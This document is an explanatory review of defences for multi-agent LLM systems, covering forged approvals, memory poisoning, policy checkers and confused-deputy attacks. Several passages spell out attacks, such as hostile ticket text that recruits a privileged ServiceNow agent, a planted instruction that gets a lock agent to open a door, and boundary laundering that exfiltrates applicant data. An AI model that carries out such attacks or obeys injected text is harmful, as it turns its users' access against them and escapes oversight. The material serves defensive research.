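Many teams ask a second agent to review risky actions. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, tested what happens when that agent is itself compromised. Their team had four roles:

- The Supervisor, an ordinary program, passed each task to the others in a fixed order.
- The Researcher retrieved documents and summarised them.
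- The Validator reviewed the task and approved or rejected it.
- The Executor carried out approved actions on a database of 1,000 email records.

The Researcher and Validator agents used the same language model, a version of Gemma 4. The researchers wrote 60 tasks, 36 safe and 24 unsafe, and ran each with three random seeds, for 180 trials in each condition. In the protected version, the Executor acted only if it had a signed, single-use approval for that task and a separate policy permitted the action. The policy's decision depended only on the proposed action and the resources it would touch, not on the documents or the Validator's reasoning.

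Safin and colleagues measured the Judgment Bypass Rate, which is the share of attacked unsafe tasks in which the attack got around the Validator's review. They also measured the Unsafe Action Rate, which is the share of unsafe tasks that the Executor carried out. The Unsafe Action Rate alone would not reveal even a thoroughly compromised Validator if the system still blocked every harmful action.

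One attack poisoned the team's shared memory with a forged approval. The other placed a forged approval in a document that the Researcher retrieved.

| Attack | Protection | Review bypassed | Unsafe tasks carried out | Safe tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned memory | None | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Poisoned memory | Signed approval and policy | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Forged approval in a document | None | 0% | 0% | 59% |
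| Forged approval in a document | Signed approval and policy | 0% | 0% | 49% |
| Forged approval in a document | Signed approval, policy and filter | 4% | 0% | 7% |

With poisoned memory, the protection cut unsafe actions from 100% to 0% even though the Validator remained compromised in every trial. The researchers ensured the compromise by replacing the Validator with a routine that forged approvals without calling the model. The result shows what happens after a reviewer is compromised, but not how easily poisoned memory would fool a real one.

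They then tested the signed approvals and the policy separately against an attacker who had the signing key. Signed approvals alone stopped nothing, and the policy alone did as well as both together. A valid signature shows only that somebody with the key approved an action, which doesn't help once the attacker has the key. Signatures may still be useful against attackers without the key, since they prevent forgery and reuse, but the experiment didn't test this. The comparison also used only one seed.

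The Validator detected the forged document and never approved an unsafe task, but the forgery also led it to reject about half of the safe ones. The policy can only block actions, so it couldn't reverse these rejections. The fall from 59% to 49% in the table is probably due to chance, because the results varied a lot between seeds.

Safin and colleagues dealt with this by adding a filter, which used the same model to remove claims of prior approval before the Validator read the summary. The share of safe tasks blocked fell from 49% to 7%. With the suspicious text gone, the Validator approved three of the 72 unsafe tasks (4%), and the policy blocked all three. These are the only trials in the table where the policy caught a mistake by a working reviewer, so they are arguably more informative than the hundreds in which the researchers made the reviewer fail.

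The 0% figures also depend on the policy being right. The main policy copied the researchers' labels of which tasks were safe, so it was guaranteed to match them. A second policy, written by hand without using the labels, also matched them on all 60 tasks, but the same group had written the tasks. The study used one model and one framework, and its forged approvals were conspicuous. A policy that doesn't take the attacker's text as input should work with other models too, but a company's policy will have gaps that this one didn't.

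### Where the rules come from

Somebody or something has to write the policy. The table gives a rule that each method might produce for the payments agent.

| Source | Possible rule | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | No refund may exceed the price of the order | People have to foresee each kind of task |
| Derived from published permissions | The agent may read orders and issue refunds | Too coarse to limit amounts or recipients |
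| Generated for each task | Up to $45 on ticket 4417 | The model that writes it can make mistakes |
| Inferred from use | Up to $120, the largest refund in a trial period | Blocks unusual but proper requests |

Handwritten rules work well for a narrow, repetitive job such as refunds, where a few limits cover almost every case. They work poorly for a general office assistant, because nobody can list in advance everything its users will ask for.

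### Progent

In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the rules for each task and ordinary code enforces them. Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes a new policy that also allows reading email and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the account name, the model narrows the Slack rule to messages to that account. If one of the emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, the code blocks the action because no rule permits it.

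The difficulty is that the model has to read untrusted text to update the policy, so an attacker can try to influence the update. Progent therefore compares the old and new policies before it applies a change. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, the new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that it allows nothing new. A solver, a program that can settle logical questions of this kind exactly, does the comparison. Any expansion needs approval, from a person or from a rule set in advance.

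The researchers tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks with hostile text in the data. With GPT-4o, attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On another benchmark, ASB, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%, and most of the remaining failures involved hostile tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Handwritten rules brought the ASB rate to 0%. According to *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), agents with Progent completed slightly fewer AgentDojo tasks than agents without it when nobody attacked (76.3% against 79.4%). Under attack they completed more (61.3% against 54.0%), because the agent could carry on after a refusal.

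Shi and colleagues obtained the 1.0% result with a setting that approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The result therefore came from the model writing sensible rules, not from the guarantee against unapproved expansion. Even the first policy, left unchanged for the whole task, reduced attack success to 2.5%. Attack success fell to 0% when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so this review might not be much work.

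*Agent-Sentry* (2026), which proposes a competing defence, reports less favourable results for Progent. On Agent-Sentry's own benchmark, Progent blocked 97.7% of attacks, but agents completed only 69.2% of legitimate tasks. In one example, the attack and some legitimate tasks all involved sending something to a person called Lily, so a list of permitted recipients could not block the attack without also blocking those tasks. On a second benchmark, agents completed more legitimate tasks (93.7%), but Progent blocked fewer attacks (88.4%).

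Shi and colleagues also tried Progent on a team with a coordinator and six specialised agents, where it stopped more than 95% of the attacks that had previously succeeded. They applied one policy to the whole team because all the agents worked for the same user. In the imaginary company, a single policy that allowed a refund would allow it no matter which agent requested it. Progent can also give each agent its own policy, which would suit this company better, but the experiment didn't test that.

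### MiniScope

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, avoid having a model write the rules. They use the scopes that services such as Gmail and Slack already publish for OAuth. A scope is a named permission that covers a set of operations, such as reading all of a user's calendars. MiniScope works as follows:

1. The agent submits a plan that lists the calls it intends to make.
2. A program finds the smallest permissions that cover the plan.
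3. The user approves any that the agent doesn't already have, for one operation, for the session or permanently.
4. Another program checks each call against the approved permissions, then adds the user's real credential and forwards it.

Step 2 is harder than it looks because several scopes often permit the same operation. In Google Calendar this is true of 24 of the 37 operations. MiniScope treats the choice as an optimisation problem. For each scope v, let xᵥ be 1 if the program selects it and 0 if not, and let cost(v) be the number of operations it permits. The program then minimises

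∑ᵥ cost(v) xᵥ,

provided that at least one selected scope covers each call in the plan. Suppose a task has to look up an order and a customer. One scope covers reading orders (6 operations), another covers reading customers (8), and a third covers reading all records (20). The program picks the first two, because 14 is less than 20.

Zhu and colleagues compared MiniScope with asking a language model to choose the permissions, using invented requests for ten real applications. Commercial models found the smallest set in 70–83% of cases and open models in 20–34%. MiniScope added 1–6% to the running time. The researchers also found that six of the connectors linking ChatGPT and Claude to outside services requested more permissions than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested permissions for 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. The extra operations included changing and deleting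 emails, although ChatGPT presented the connector as read-only.

Counting operations is a crude measure of danger because it gives reading a payroll file the same weight as reading a lunch menu. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) raises a related problem, that a task can have more than one smallest sufficient permission. For example, a task might work with either of two sets of scopes, one exposing every invoice and the other every customer's address. Neither set contains the other, so somebody has to decide which exposure is worse.

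MiniScope has two larger gaps. It doesn't check values within a scope, so an agent that may post to Slack can post to anyone in the workspace. It also relies on a plan from the agent, which may already be compromised. If a hostile email adds a deletion to the plan, MiniScope will work out the smallest permission for deletion, and the user has to notice that the request is odd. Zhu and colleagues tested only single agents. In a team of agents, the user may be even less likely to know why an agent several steps away is requesting a permission.

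### Rules inferred from use

*AgentGuardian* (2026) records an agent's tool calls during a trial period and turns them into a policy. The policy permits the recorded sequences of tools and sets numerical limits from the largest values observed. This takes little effort and can capture habits that nobody thought to write down, such as always looking up an order before refunding it. But the policy will block a legitimate refund if it is larger than any in the trial. The company also has to be sure nobody attacked the agent during the trial, or the policy may permit the attack.

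*Ajar* (2026) points out that the excess permissions that matter in a policy never appear in logs, because ordinary runs don't use them. It tests five defences, including Progent, with calls that the ordinary task never made. A company could test its own policy the same way, for instance by submitting a refund on a closed ticket to see whether the policy allows it.

### What a policy check misses

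Even a good policy can check only what is visible in the call. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026) tested a policy program on AgentDojo by replaying the correct calls for each task and the calls that each attacker wanted. The policy allowed every call needed for 91 of 97 ordinary tasks and blocked 523 of 588 attacks. It blocked over 99% of the attacks in banking and office work, but only 75% in Slack and 66% in travel. In those two settings, the attacker often wanted the agent to do something ordinary, such as message a colleague or post a hotel review, and the harm was in the wording. Five of the six ordinary tasks that the policy wrongly blocked involved inviting somebody whose email address the agent had found on a web page, which is hard for a policy to distinguish from an attack.

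Stricter rules stop more attacks but also prevent much more legitimate work. In another test from the same paper, the program refused 75% of hostile requests and 5% of legitimate ones at its normal setting. At a stricter setting, it refused 92% of hostile requests and 38% of legitimate ones. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports a similar trade-off with a policy that tracks where data came from. Attack success fell from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 83.7% to 62.5%.

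At the imaginary company, a policy check can therefore stop a refund to the wrong card or for the wrong amount, but it can't verify that the customer's parcel went missing.

### Asking a person

An alternative is to have a person approve each action. People can notice things that no rule mentions, but they tire. Users of Anthropic's Claude Code approved about 93% of its permission requests and paid less attention as the requests piled up. The drop in attention is a problem, though the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests probably deserved approval.

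Anthropic first responded by having Claude Code ask for permission less often. It added a sandbox in which Claude Code could read files and change those in its working folder without asking, but could not use the network by default. Permission requests fell by 84%. A developer who had been answering 100 requests a day would now answer 16 and could give each one more thought, though the 84% figure doesn't measure whether people do.

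Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often while it worked. This may be a sensible way to supervise one agent, but Anthropic expects it to work less well with several. A person can't watch five agents at once and notice when one of them drifts from its task.

Approval also has to come before the action it governs. Anthropic received three reports of flaws in Claude Code that let a project's files run code before the user had agreed to trust the project. Claude Code read the project's settings during start-up, before asking the user whether to trust it. Anthropic fixed this by having Claude Code read those settings only after the user had answered.

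In the MiniScope study, Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use and found that users had to confirm between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were. That many requests could easily bring back approval fatigue. Progent's 6% looks more manageable. However, its 0% attack success with human review assumed a reviewer who never granted open-ended access to sensitive tools and always spotted a malicious address, and real reviewers will do worse, especially late in the day.

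It therefore makes sense to let a policy check decide the routine cases and to ask people only about the few actions that are costly or hard to undo. The imaginary company could automatically approve refunds under $100 that pass every check, and ask an employee about the rest.

### What the government agencies recommend

The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies similarly recommends a central point that approves or denies every request while the system is running. This would prevent the failure in the agencies' customer support scenario, where an agent kept using a permission it had received at start-up. A central point also makes it easier to keep the rules consistent, but, like a credential broker, it needs close protection.

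The agencies want designers or operators to decide when an agent needs human approval, because a compromised agent left to decide for itself would conclude that it didn't need any. They recommend sorting actions by their likely impact and whether they can be reversed, and requiring approval where a mistake would have serious consequences, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. A person should review any request to delete logs before it is carried out, which would have stopped the insider in the update scenario. A similar rule would have made the assistant in the Australian gym case ask before it removed another customer from the waiting list.

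The agencies would also forbid agents from changing their own privileges and would have an uncertain agent stop and refer the matter to a person. The second rule relies on the agent's own judgement, so it helps when the agent is honestly confused but not against an attacker.

For decisions with moderate stakes, the agencies suggest approval by several agents, adding a person only when the stakes are high. This recommendation looks weaker in light of Safin and colleagues' experiment. Several reviewing agents are better than one if they fail independently, but if they run on the same model and read the same poisoned notes, they may well all make the same mistake. A company should therefore also run a policy check on the actions they approve.

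The agencies' broadest advice is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and to widen their access gradually with experience. Taken literally, this would rule out the payments agent, no matter how good its policy check is. Many companies already use agents for riskier or more sensitive tasks, and those companies need the policy check most.

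## How can a restricted agent be kept from acting through a more powerful one?

A company can allow or refuse a powerful agent's action based on who requested it or what text influenced it, as well as on the agent's own permissions. Without such a limit, a restricted agent can easily get around a policy check. The check would stop the inbox agent from calling the refund tool, but the inbox agent can ask the payments agent, which is allowed to issue refunds. Researchers' proposed remedies stop many such attacks, but they also block some requests that agents need to make of each other.

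### The confused deputy

The problem is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operators let it write to any file there, including the company's billing records. A user who had no right to change the billing file named it as the place for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it.

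Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it drew authority from both the user and the operators and had no way to indicate which it was using. Its code was correct until the operators gave the compiler the extra right.

Making the compiler refuse to write to that directory wouldn't have worked, because some users had good reasons to put output there. Checking for the billing file by name wouldn't have been enough either, since the directory held other sensitive files. Tymshare then let the compiler choose which of its two authorities to use for each file, but other programs soon needed more than two. Hardy's solution was to have the user hand over the right to write to a file along with its name, so a user who can't write to the billing file has no such right to hand over. Attenuated tokens apply the same idea to agents.

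Agents are worse off than the compiler in one respect, because a model reads its instructions, a colleague's message and a stranger's email as one stretch of text, while the compiler's code kept the user's file name separate from its own. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes the resulting attack this way: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." The wording of a request doesn't settle whether it is an attack. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an instruction to delete a certain file, which may be routine tidying if the user wrote it and an attack if it came from a web page.

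### The ServiceNow case

In 2025 Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, showed that a restricted agent could act through a more powerful one in Now Assist, a commercial product from the business software company ServiceNow. Now Assist lets AI agents find each other and divide a task between them. By default, agents published to the same channel joined one team and could call on one another, often without the customer realising it.

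Costello set up two agents that only an administrator could use. One summarised support tickets, and the other could read and change records. Costello then put hostile text in a ticket, using an account that could create tickets but not read other people's. When the administrator had the first agent process that ticket, the agent recruited the more powerful one, which copied a restricted ticket's contents into one the attacker could read. In other tests, agents gave an attacker's account administrator rights or emailed data out of the system. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

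According to The Hacker News (2025), ServiceNow replied that the system works as intended and updated its documentation to explain the risk. The reply is right in a narrow sense, because no agent exceeded its permissions. Now Assist agents normally run with the rights of the user who started the interaction. That user was an administrator, so the system allowed every action, regardless of the rights of the person who wrote the ticket.

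Limiting an agent to actions that both it and the user are allowed to take would have made no difference here, for the same reason. Limiting it to actions the task requires would have helped, since summarising a ticket doesn't require copying another one.

Costello recommends that a person approve the actions of powerful tools, and that companies split their agents into small teams so that an agent that reads tickets can't call on one that changes records. AppOmni sells a monitoring product for these agents, but neither measure depends on it. Splitting a team has almost no downside if its agents never needed to cooperate. The agents in the imaginary company do need to, so the company has to allow some requests between them and refuse others.

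### Acting only with shared rights

The simplest rule is that a deputy may do for a requester only what both of them have the right to do. This is the overlap between a user's rights and an agent's, extended to requests between agents. The table applies the rule to the imaginary company, using the access each agent's job requires.

| Request | Does the requester have the right? | Result |
|---|---|---|
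| The inbox agent asks the payments agent for a false refund | No | Stops an attack |
| The inbox agent asks the payments agent for a genuine refund | No | Stops legitimate work |
| The supervisor asks the records agent to correct an address | No | Stops legitimate work |
| A trainee with viewing rights asks the records agent to edit an entry | No | Stops a misuse |
| A manager with editing rights asks the records agent to edit an entry | Yes | Allows legitimate work |

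The rule works well between people and agents but badly between agents, because the company deliberately divided the agents' rights so that they hardly overlap outside the shared notes. Somebody will then be tempted to get work moving again by giving the inbox agent the right to issue refunds. An attacker who took over the inbox agent could then issue refunds without the payments agent.

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, extend the rule to everyone whose information influenced an action. Suppose X is the set of these people and agents, and P(u, a) means that u has the right to take action a. The system may then allow only the actions in

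Permitted(X) = {a : P(u, a) for every u in X}.

In their example, Ava asks an agent to update a customer record with a status from a report that Ben wrote. Because the value comes from Ben's report, the system allows the update only if both Ava and Ben have permission to make it. This version would have stopped the attack on ServiceNow's agents, because the author of the hostile ticket didn't have permission to read the restricted ticket.

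Buckley and Schroeder de Witt also argue that a model can't apply such a rule just by reading the text. Suppose two runs contain exactly the same text, but an authorised person wrote a certain document in one run and an attacker wrote it in the other. A check that depends only on the text must give the same answer both times, so it is wrong in one of them. To be right in both, it needs a record of who wrote what.

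Each new contributor can only shrink the set of permitted actions, so the order in which an agent reads things matters. Suppose Ava's document calls for an action that only Ava may take, and Ben's for one that only Ben may take. An agent that reads both documents before acting can take neither action, but two separate runs with one document each can complete both. If a single action needs both documents, neither reordering nor splitting the work helps. A refund has the same problem because it depends on an email from a customer who has no right to issue refunds.

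The company can get around this by defining its actions more narrowly. It might let any customer trigger a refund of an order's price to the card that paid for it, once the records agent has confirmed that the order exists, without letting customers issue refunds in general. The customer and the payments agent would then share that one permission. The company would have to list the actions that strangers may trigger, which is tedious but probably worth doing anyway. The limits on amount and card need separate checks, because *Conflux* treats a permission as covering a kind of action and not the values in it.

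The rule also relies on accurate provenance, including for copied text. Even a perfect list of authors can miss an influence. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt describe a compromised relay that delivers one person's genuine message and withholds a contradictory message from another. In the company, a compromised supervisor could influence a payment without writing anything, by withholding a note that the customer had already received a refund.

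So far the case for the general rule is theoretical. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that the rule prevents this misuse of rights if the records are accurate and the system checks every action, but they make no claim about how much useful work it still allows. Their result also doesn't cover agents that delegate to each other, as those in the imaginary company do.

### SEAgent

Another approach is to track information as it moves between agents and tools, and to block sensitive actions that follow from a suspicious source. Ji, Wu and colleagues built a system that does this, called SEAgent, in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026).

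In one attack on a simulated smart home, a user installed a web search agent from an outside source, unaware that hidden instructions told it to ask, before each search, for the front door to be unlocked. The search agent had no access to the lock, but it could message all the other agents, and the lock agent obeyed its request.

SEAgent draws a graph of each round of work, from a user's request until the agents stop calling tools. Its points are users, agents, tools and databases. When one agent sends a message to another, SEAgent adds an arrow between them. When an agent calls a tool, SEAgent adds an arrow from the agent to the tool, and another back if the tool returns a result.

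Every tool also has fixed labels for whether it acts on something local, external or physical, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the operation is, and whether its output may be private or hostile. Each agent has a single label, either "trusted" for a verified source or "unfiltered" for an unverified one. Databases have labels for privacy and trustworthiness.

Before a tool runs, SEAgent compares the graph with a list of policies. The one against confused deputies has three lines.

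| Line | Text | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | `deny` | Block the tool call if the other two lines match |
| Path | `agent:$A -> * -> tool:$B` | Look for a path from some agent A, through something else, to a tool B |
| Rule | `A.integrity=="UNFILTERED" AND (B.sensitivity!="LOW")` | Match only if A is unverified and B is more than slightly sensitive |

In the smart home, the path runs from the search agent through the lock agent to the unlocking tool. SEAgent blocks the call because the search agent is unverified and the tool is highly sensitive. The lock agent's own permissions don't affect the decision.

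Ji and colleagues say that the star in the path covers indirect routes, but their printed matching procedure compares a policy only with paths that have the same number of points. Taken literally, the procedure makes the star stand for exactly one point, so a request relayed through two agents would get past the policy. They may well have meant any number of points, so anyone who builds on the design should test a longer chain.

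### Keeping each agent's history apart

Information can also travel from one round to the next in an agent's memory, so SEAgent clears both the graph and the agent's context after every round. Keeping the old graph would cause false alarms, for instance by linking a web search in the morning to an unrelated photo request in the afternoon. Clearing only the graph could leave a hostile instruction in the agent's context for the next request, with no record of its origin.

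SEAgent keeps a dictionary of past requests and tool results so that agents can use them later. Each entry has a number and a recorded source. When a new request arrives, a separate language model picks the numbers of the relevant entries, and SEAgent puts those entries back into the agent's context and restores the links from their sources. The model can choose entries but not rewrite them, so a hostile web page remains linked to the tool that fetched it. Each agent and each user has a separate dictionary, which stops one agent from planting text in another's history.

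Shared storage remains a gap. Under Ji and colleagues' rules for drawing the graph, each tool call becomes a new point, and no arrow connects the call that writes a note to the later call that reads it. If the inbox agent leaves a false refund note in the shared file, the graph won't connect that agent to the refund. Labelling the whole file as unfiltered would make the policies block every refund based on it, while labelling it as trusted would let the false note through. Shared notes need a record of where each entry came from, which SEAgent's labels don't supply.

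### How well SEAgent works

Ji and colleagues compared SEAgent with an unprotected agent and with IsolateGPT, an earlier defence. IsolateGPT puts each tool in a separate compartment with its own language model, and a central model plans the task and assigns the parts. On AgentDojo, attacks using hostile text succeeded in 39% of cases against the unprotected agent, 0.8% against IsolateGPT and 0% against SEAgent. No attacks in InjecAgent, another benchmark, succeeded against SEAgent either. The researchers then extended InjecAgent with attacks that use poisoned documents in a database. When the documents reached IsolateGPT's central model, 43% to 55% of these attacks succeeded, depending on the kind of harm.

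These benchmarks mostly test whether text in a tool's output can hijack an agent. Ji and colleagues found no large benchmark for confused deputies, so the evidence that SEAgent stops them comes from the smart home case. The researchers had labelled the search agent as unverified and written a policy for this kind of path. The result therefore shows that the mechanism works, but not how often it would catch an attack in practice.

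The defence's effect on ordinary work was measured with API-Bank, a benchmark with 52 tools, after each conversation was rewritten as a single request. Correctness is the share of tool calls that matched the expected answer, and a false alarm is an ordinary task that the defence treats as an attack.

| Tools needed | System | Correctness | False alarms | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Unprotected | 70% | – | 10.8 s |
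| One | IsolateGPT | 54% | 5% | 22.0 s |
| One | SEAgent | 75% | 0% | 9.0 s |
| Two | Unprotected | 79% | – | 10.4 s |
| Two | IsolateGPT | 37% | 18% | 34.1 s |
| Two | SEAgent | 71% | 0% | 11.2 s |
| Three or more | Unprotected | 63% | – | 15.5 s |
| Three or more | IsolateGPT | 37% | 6% | 64.4 s |
| Three or more | SEAgent | 68% | 5% | 12.8 s |

SEAgent clearly beats IsolateGPT here, but its memory was switched off. In another test with the memory on, SEAgent's correctness on tasks with two tools was only 50%, compared with 74% for the unprotected agent. Ji and colleagues conclude that there was no noticeable degradation, because the averages over all tasks were closer (68% and 73%). That seems generous, because needing two tools is not unusual and losing about a third of the correct calls on such tasks is a problem.

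SEAgent met 63% of goals in a test with a team of five agents and 74% with a team of nine, compared with 52% and 72% for unprotected teams. It also used about a third fewer tokens. But language models simulated the tools, so the researchers left the tools unlabeled and switched off the policies. The results show that the memory works in a team. A company would most want to know how much legitimate cooperation the policies would block, which this test didn't measure.

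### SEAgent's assumptions

SEAgent assumes that its tools come from a trusted supplier. This assumption excludes tool servers that hide instructions in their descriptions and remote tools that change after the customer approves them.

It also depends on correct labels. In a test on 80 tools, a language model's labels agreed closely with people's overall, but least well on sensitivity, which most of the policies rely on. For example, the model rated a tool that opens web pages as low in sensitivity, while people rated it moderate because it could lead a user to a phishing site. People corrected the labels for the main tests, so the 0% results assume that somebody has checked every tool.

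Even a correct label can go out of date. SEAgent doesn't change labels while the system is running, so an agent from a verified source stays trusted after an attacker takes it over. The policy on agents would then miss the compromised inbox agent. A separate policy on unfiltered tool output might still stop the refund, since the hostile text came from an email, but it would also stop genuine refunds.

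Loosening a label to prevent false alarms can also help an attacker. SEAgent raised only two false alarms in the API-Bank test, both when an agent had consulted Wikipedia and then tried to save a health record or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest preventing these by labelling Wikipedia as trusted. But anyone can edit Wikipedia, so the change would also let an attacker's edit influence every sensitive tool in the system.

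SEAgent's weakest assumption is probably its default, which allows any action that no policy matches. This is the opposite of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults. A newly installed payroll tool with a missing label would run. For the same reason, a misspelled label could silently disable a policy. One of the printed policies refers to a label called "integrality", although the policy language only has "integrity", which is presumably a slip in the paper. A company could add a final rule that denies any unmatched call to a sensitive tool, though this would cause more false alarms.

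### CaMeL and FIDES

CaMeL and FIDES, both from 2025, go further and keep untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. In Google DeepMind's CaMeL, one language model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. Another model reads untrusted text but has no tools. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that an interpreter runs the plan and calls the reading model when the plan needs, say, a name from an email. The interpreter stores the answer with a tag that records where the value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tags and allows or refuses the call.

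Suppose Maria asks for a refund on the order mentioned in a customer's latest email. The plan might be to read the email, extract the order number, look up the order and refund the card used to pay for it. Hostile text in the email can change the extracted number, but it can't add a step that sends the customer list to a stranger.

Microsoft's FIDES lets the planning model decide what to do as it goes along. It labels every piece of data with how trustworthy it is and who may read it (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*). As in MAP-Graph, derived data inherits the restrictions on its sources, so anything based on an untrusted source is also untrusted. Under this rule, an ordinary agent that read one untrusted email could no longer take any important action. FIDES avoids this by storing the email under a name and showing the planning model only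 the name.

When the planning model needs to know what the email contains, it can have a separate model without tools answer a question in a restricted form, such as yes or no. An attacker can convey very little through a single yes or no, so a company may decide to let the planning model act on the answer. For example, the payments agent could learn that an email asks for a refund without reading the email.

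Costa and colleagues found no real successes among the AgentDojo attacks when policy checks were on. With the checks off, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES, compared with 152 against an ordinary agent, so hiding the text helped a lot but wasn't enough. The security had a considerable drawback with GPT-4o, the main model tested.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
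|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% |

The percentages are the shares of tasks completed when nobody attacked. Many of the failures in banking were deliberate refusals, because the task was to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Others happened because GPT-4o made mistakes with the stored names. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, so the loss in completed tasks should be smaller with current models, although the deliberate refusals would remain.

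### The right action with the wrong details

Even when the plan is fixed, an attacker can still influence the details of each step. Ji and colleagues tested this on CaMeL in their smart home. The owner asked the agent to give his daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. CaMeL correctly planned to read the message and then grant access. But an attacker had added text to the message that caused the reading model to extract the attacker's ID, so CaMeL gave the attacker access instead.

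CaMeL's policies are meant to catch such cases, and a policy that accepted IDs only from trusted sources would have caught this one. But it would also have blocked the owner's genuine request, because the owner wanted the agent to take the ID from a message. The same tradeoff arises in FIDES, which can require a trusted recipient for a message while allowing untrusted text in the body. This is often sensible, but a hostile email could still produce a misleading summary.

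*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes a related attack called branch steering, in which an attacker uses hostile data to make the agents take a harmful option already in the plan. If the company's plan is to issue a refund when the tracking page shows a lost parcel, an attacker can supply a link to a fake tracking page. The agents then follow the approved plan exactly and refund a parcel that arrived. The company would do better to take the tracking number from its own order records and contact the carrier directly.

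### Trust in another agent's output

Protecting each agent separately is also not quite enough. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a team of three agents, each with its own copy of CaMeL, and asked the team to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. A database agent fetched the data, a coordinator had it summarised, and a notification agent sent the message. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database.

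The database agent and the coordinator treated the planted text as untrusted data and kept to their plans. The coordinator then put the summary into its request to the notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole request as its user's instruction, so its planning model read the planted text as trusted. The agent then sent the Slack message and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering and show that it can happen in almost any such team that has a tool with untrusted output.

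Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, separates each request into an instruction and data. The receiving agent's planning model reads the instruction but doesn't see the data, which keeps its tags. On a benchmark of team tasks, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Protecting each agent separately was therefore nearly as effective in these tests, but an attacker who knew about the gap would aim for it. Agents completed fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL, though the drop was modest with the strongest models. The researchers ran these tests without policies on the data, so the results don't resolve the objection about wrong details.

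Anthropic warns of the same danger in systems that don't use CaMeL. Having a separate agent read untrusted text can be a good defence if that agent returns structured facts instead of the text. But the main agent, or its developers, may trust those facts more than they would trust a web page because the facts came from one of their own agents. An attacker then only has to get text through the reading agent to make it seem more reliable.

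The safe approach is to give an agent's output the label of the least trustworthy thing the agent has read, as with summaries in shared memory. But applied strictly, this rule soon labels nearly everything in a team untrusted, and the agents can no longer act on each other's work. Anthropic acknowledges this trade-off and doesn't claim to have solved it. The best compromise is probably to restrict agents' answers, for example to an order number and a category instead of a summary.

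### Requests that have to get through

The payments agent has to accept some requests to be useful. The imaginary company can let the inbox agent send the payments agent only a ticket number and have the policy check determine the amount and the card, so that no wording in an email can change where the money goes.

A compromised inbox agent could still submit tickets that don't deserve a refund. If 200 tickets were open and the average order cost $60, it could cause $12,000 in refunds, all to real customers' cards. The attacker would gain little unless some of those orders were his own, but the company would still lose the money. Requiring an employee to approve any refunds beyond $1,000 a day would reduce the loss. It would also delay legitimate refunds on a busy day, and an attacker who stayed under the limit could continue until somebody noticed.

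## What happens when isolated agents share machines, networks or services?

Isolated agents can still reach each other through anything their environments share, such as a kernel, a folder, a package store or an administrator account. Limits on what agents may ask of each other don't cover these routes. If the inbox agent and the payments agent work on the same machine, and the inbox agent opens an attachment that runs code, that code may be able to read the payments agent's files without sending that agent a request.

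### Containers and virtual machines

Every program relies on a kernel, the core of the operating system, to open files, start other programs and use the network. Sandboxes differ mainly in how much of that kernel the agent's code can reach.

A container gives the programs inside it their own view of files, processes and network connections, but all the containers on a machine share its kernel. *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out that a single flaw in that kernel therefore affects every container. A hardened container adds a layer between the programs and the kernel. In gVisor, a widely used example, this layer is a second kernel that runs as ordinary software and handles the programs' requests, so fewer of them reach the machine's kernel. A virtual machine has its own complete kernel, and a program called a hypervisor separates it from the computer it runs on.

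| Environment | What each agent has to itself | What the agents still share underneath |
|---|---|---|
| Container | A view of files, processes and the network | The machine's kernel |
| Hardened container | The same, plus a software kernel that handles its requests | The machine's kernel, with less of it exposed |
| Virtual machine | A full kernel, file system and list of processes | The hypervisor and the hardware |

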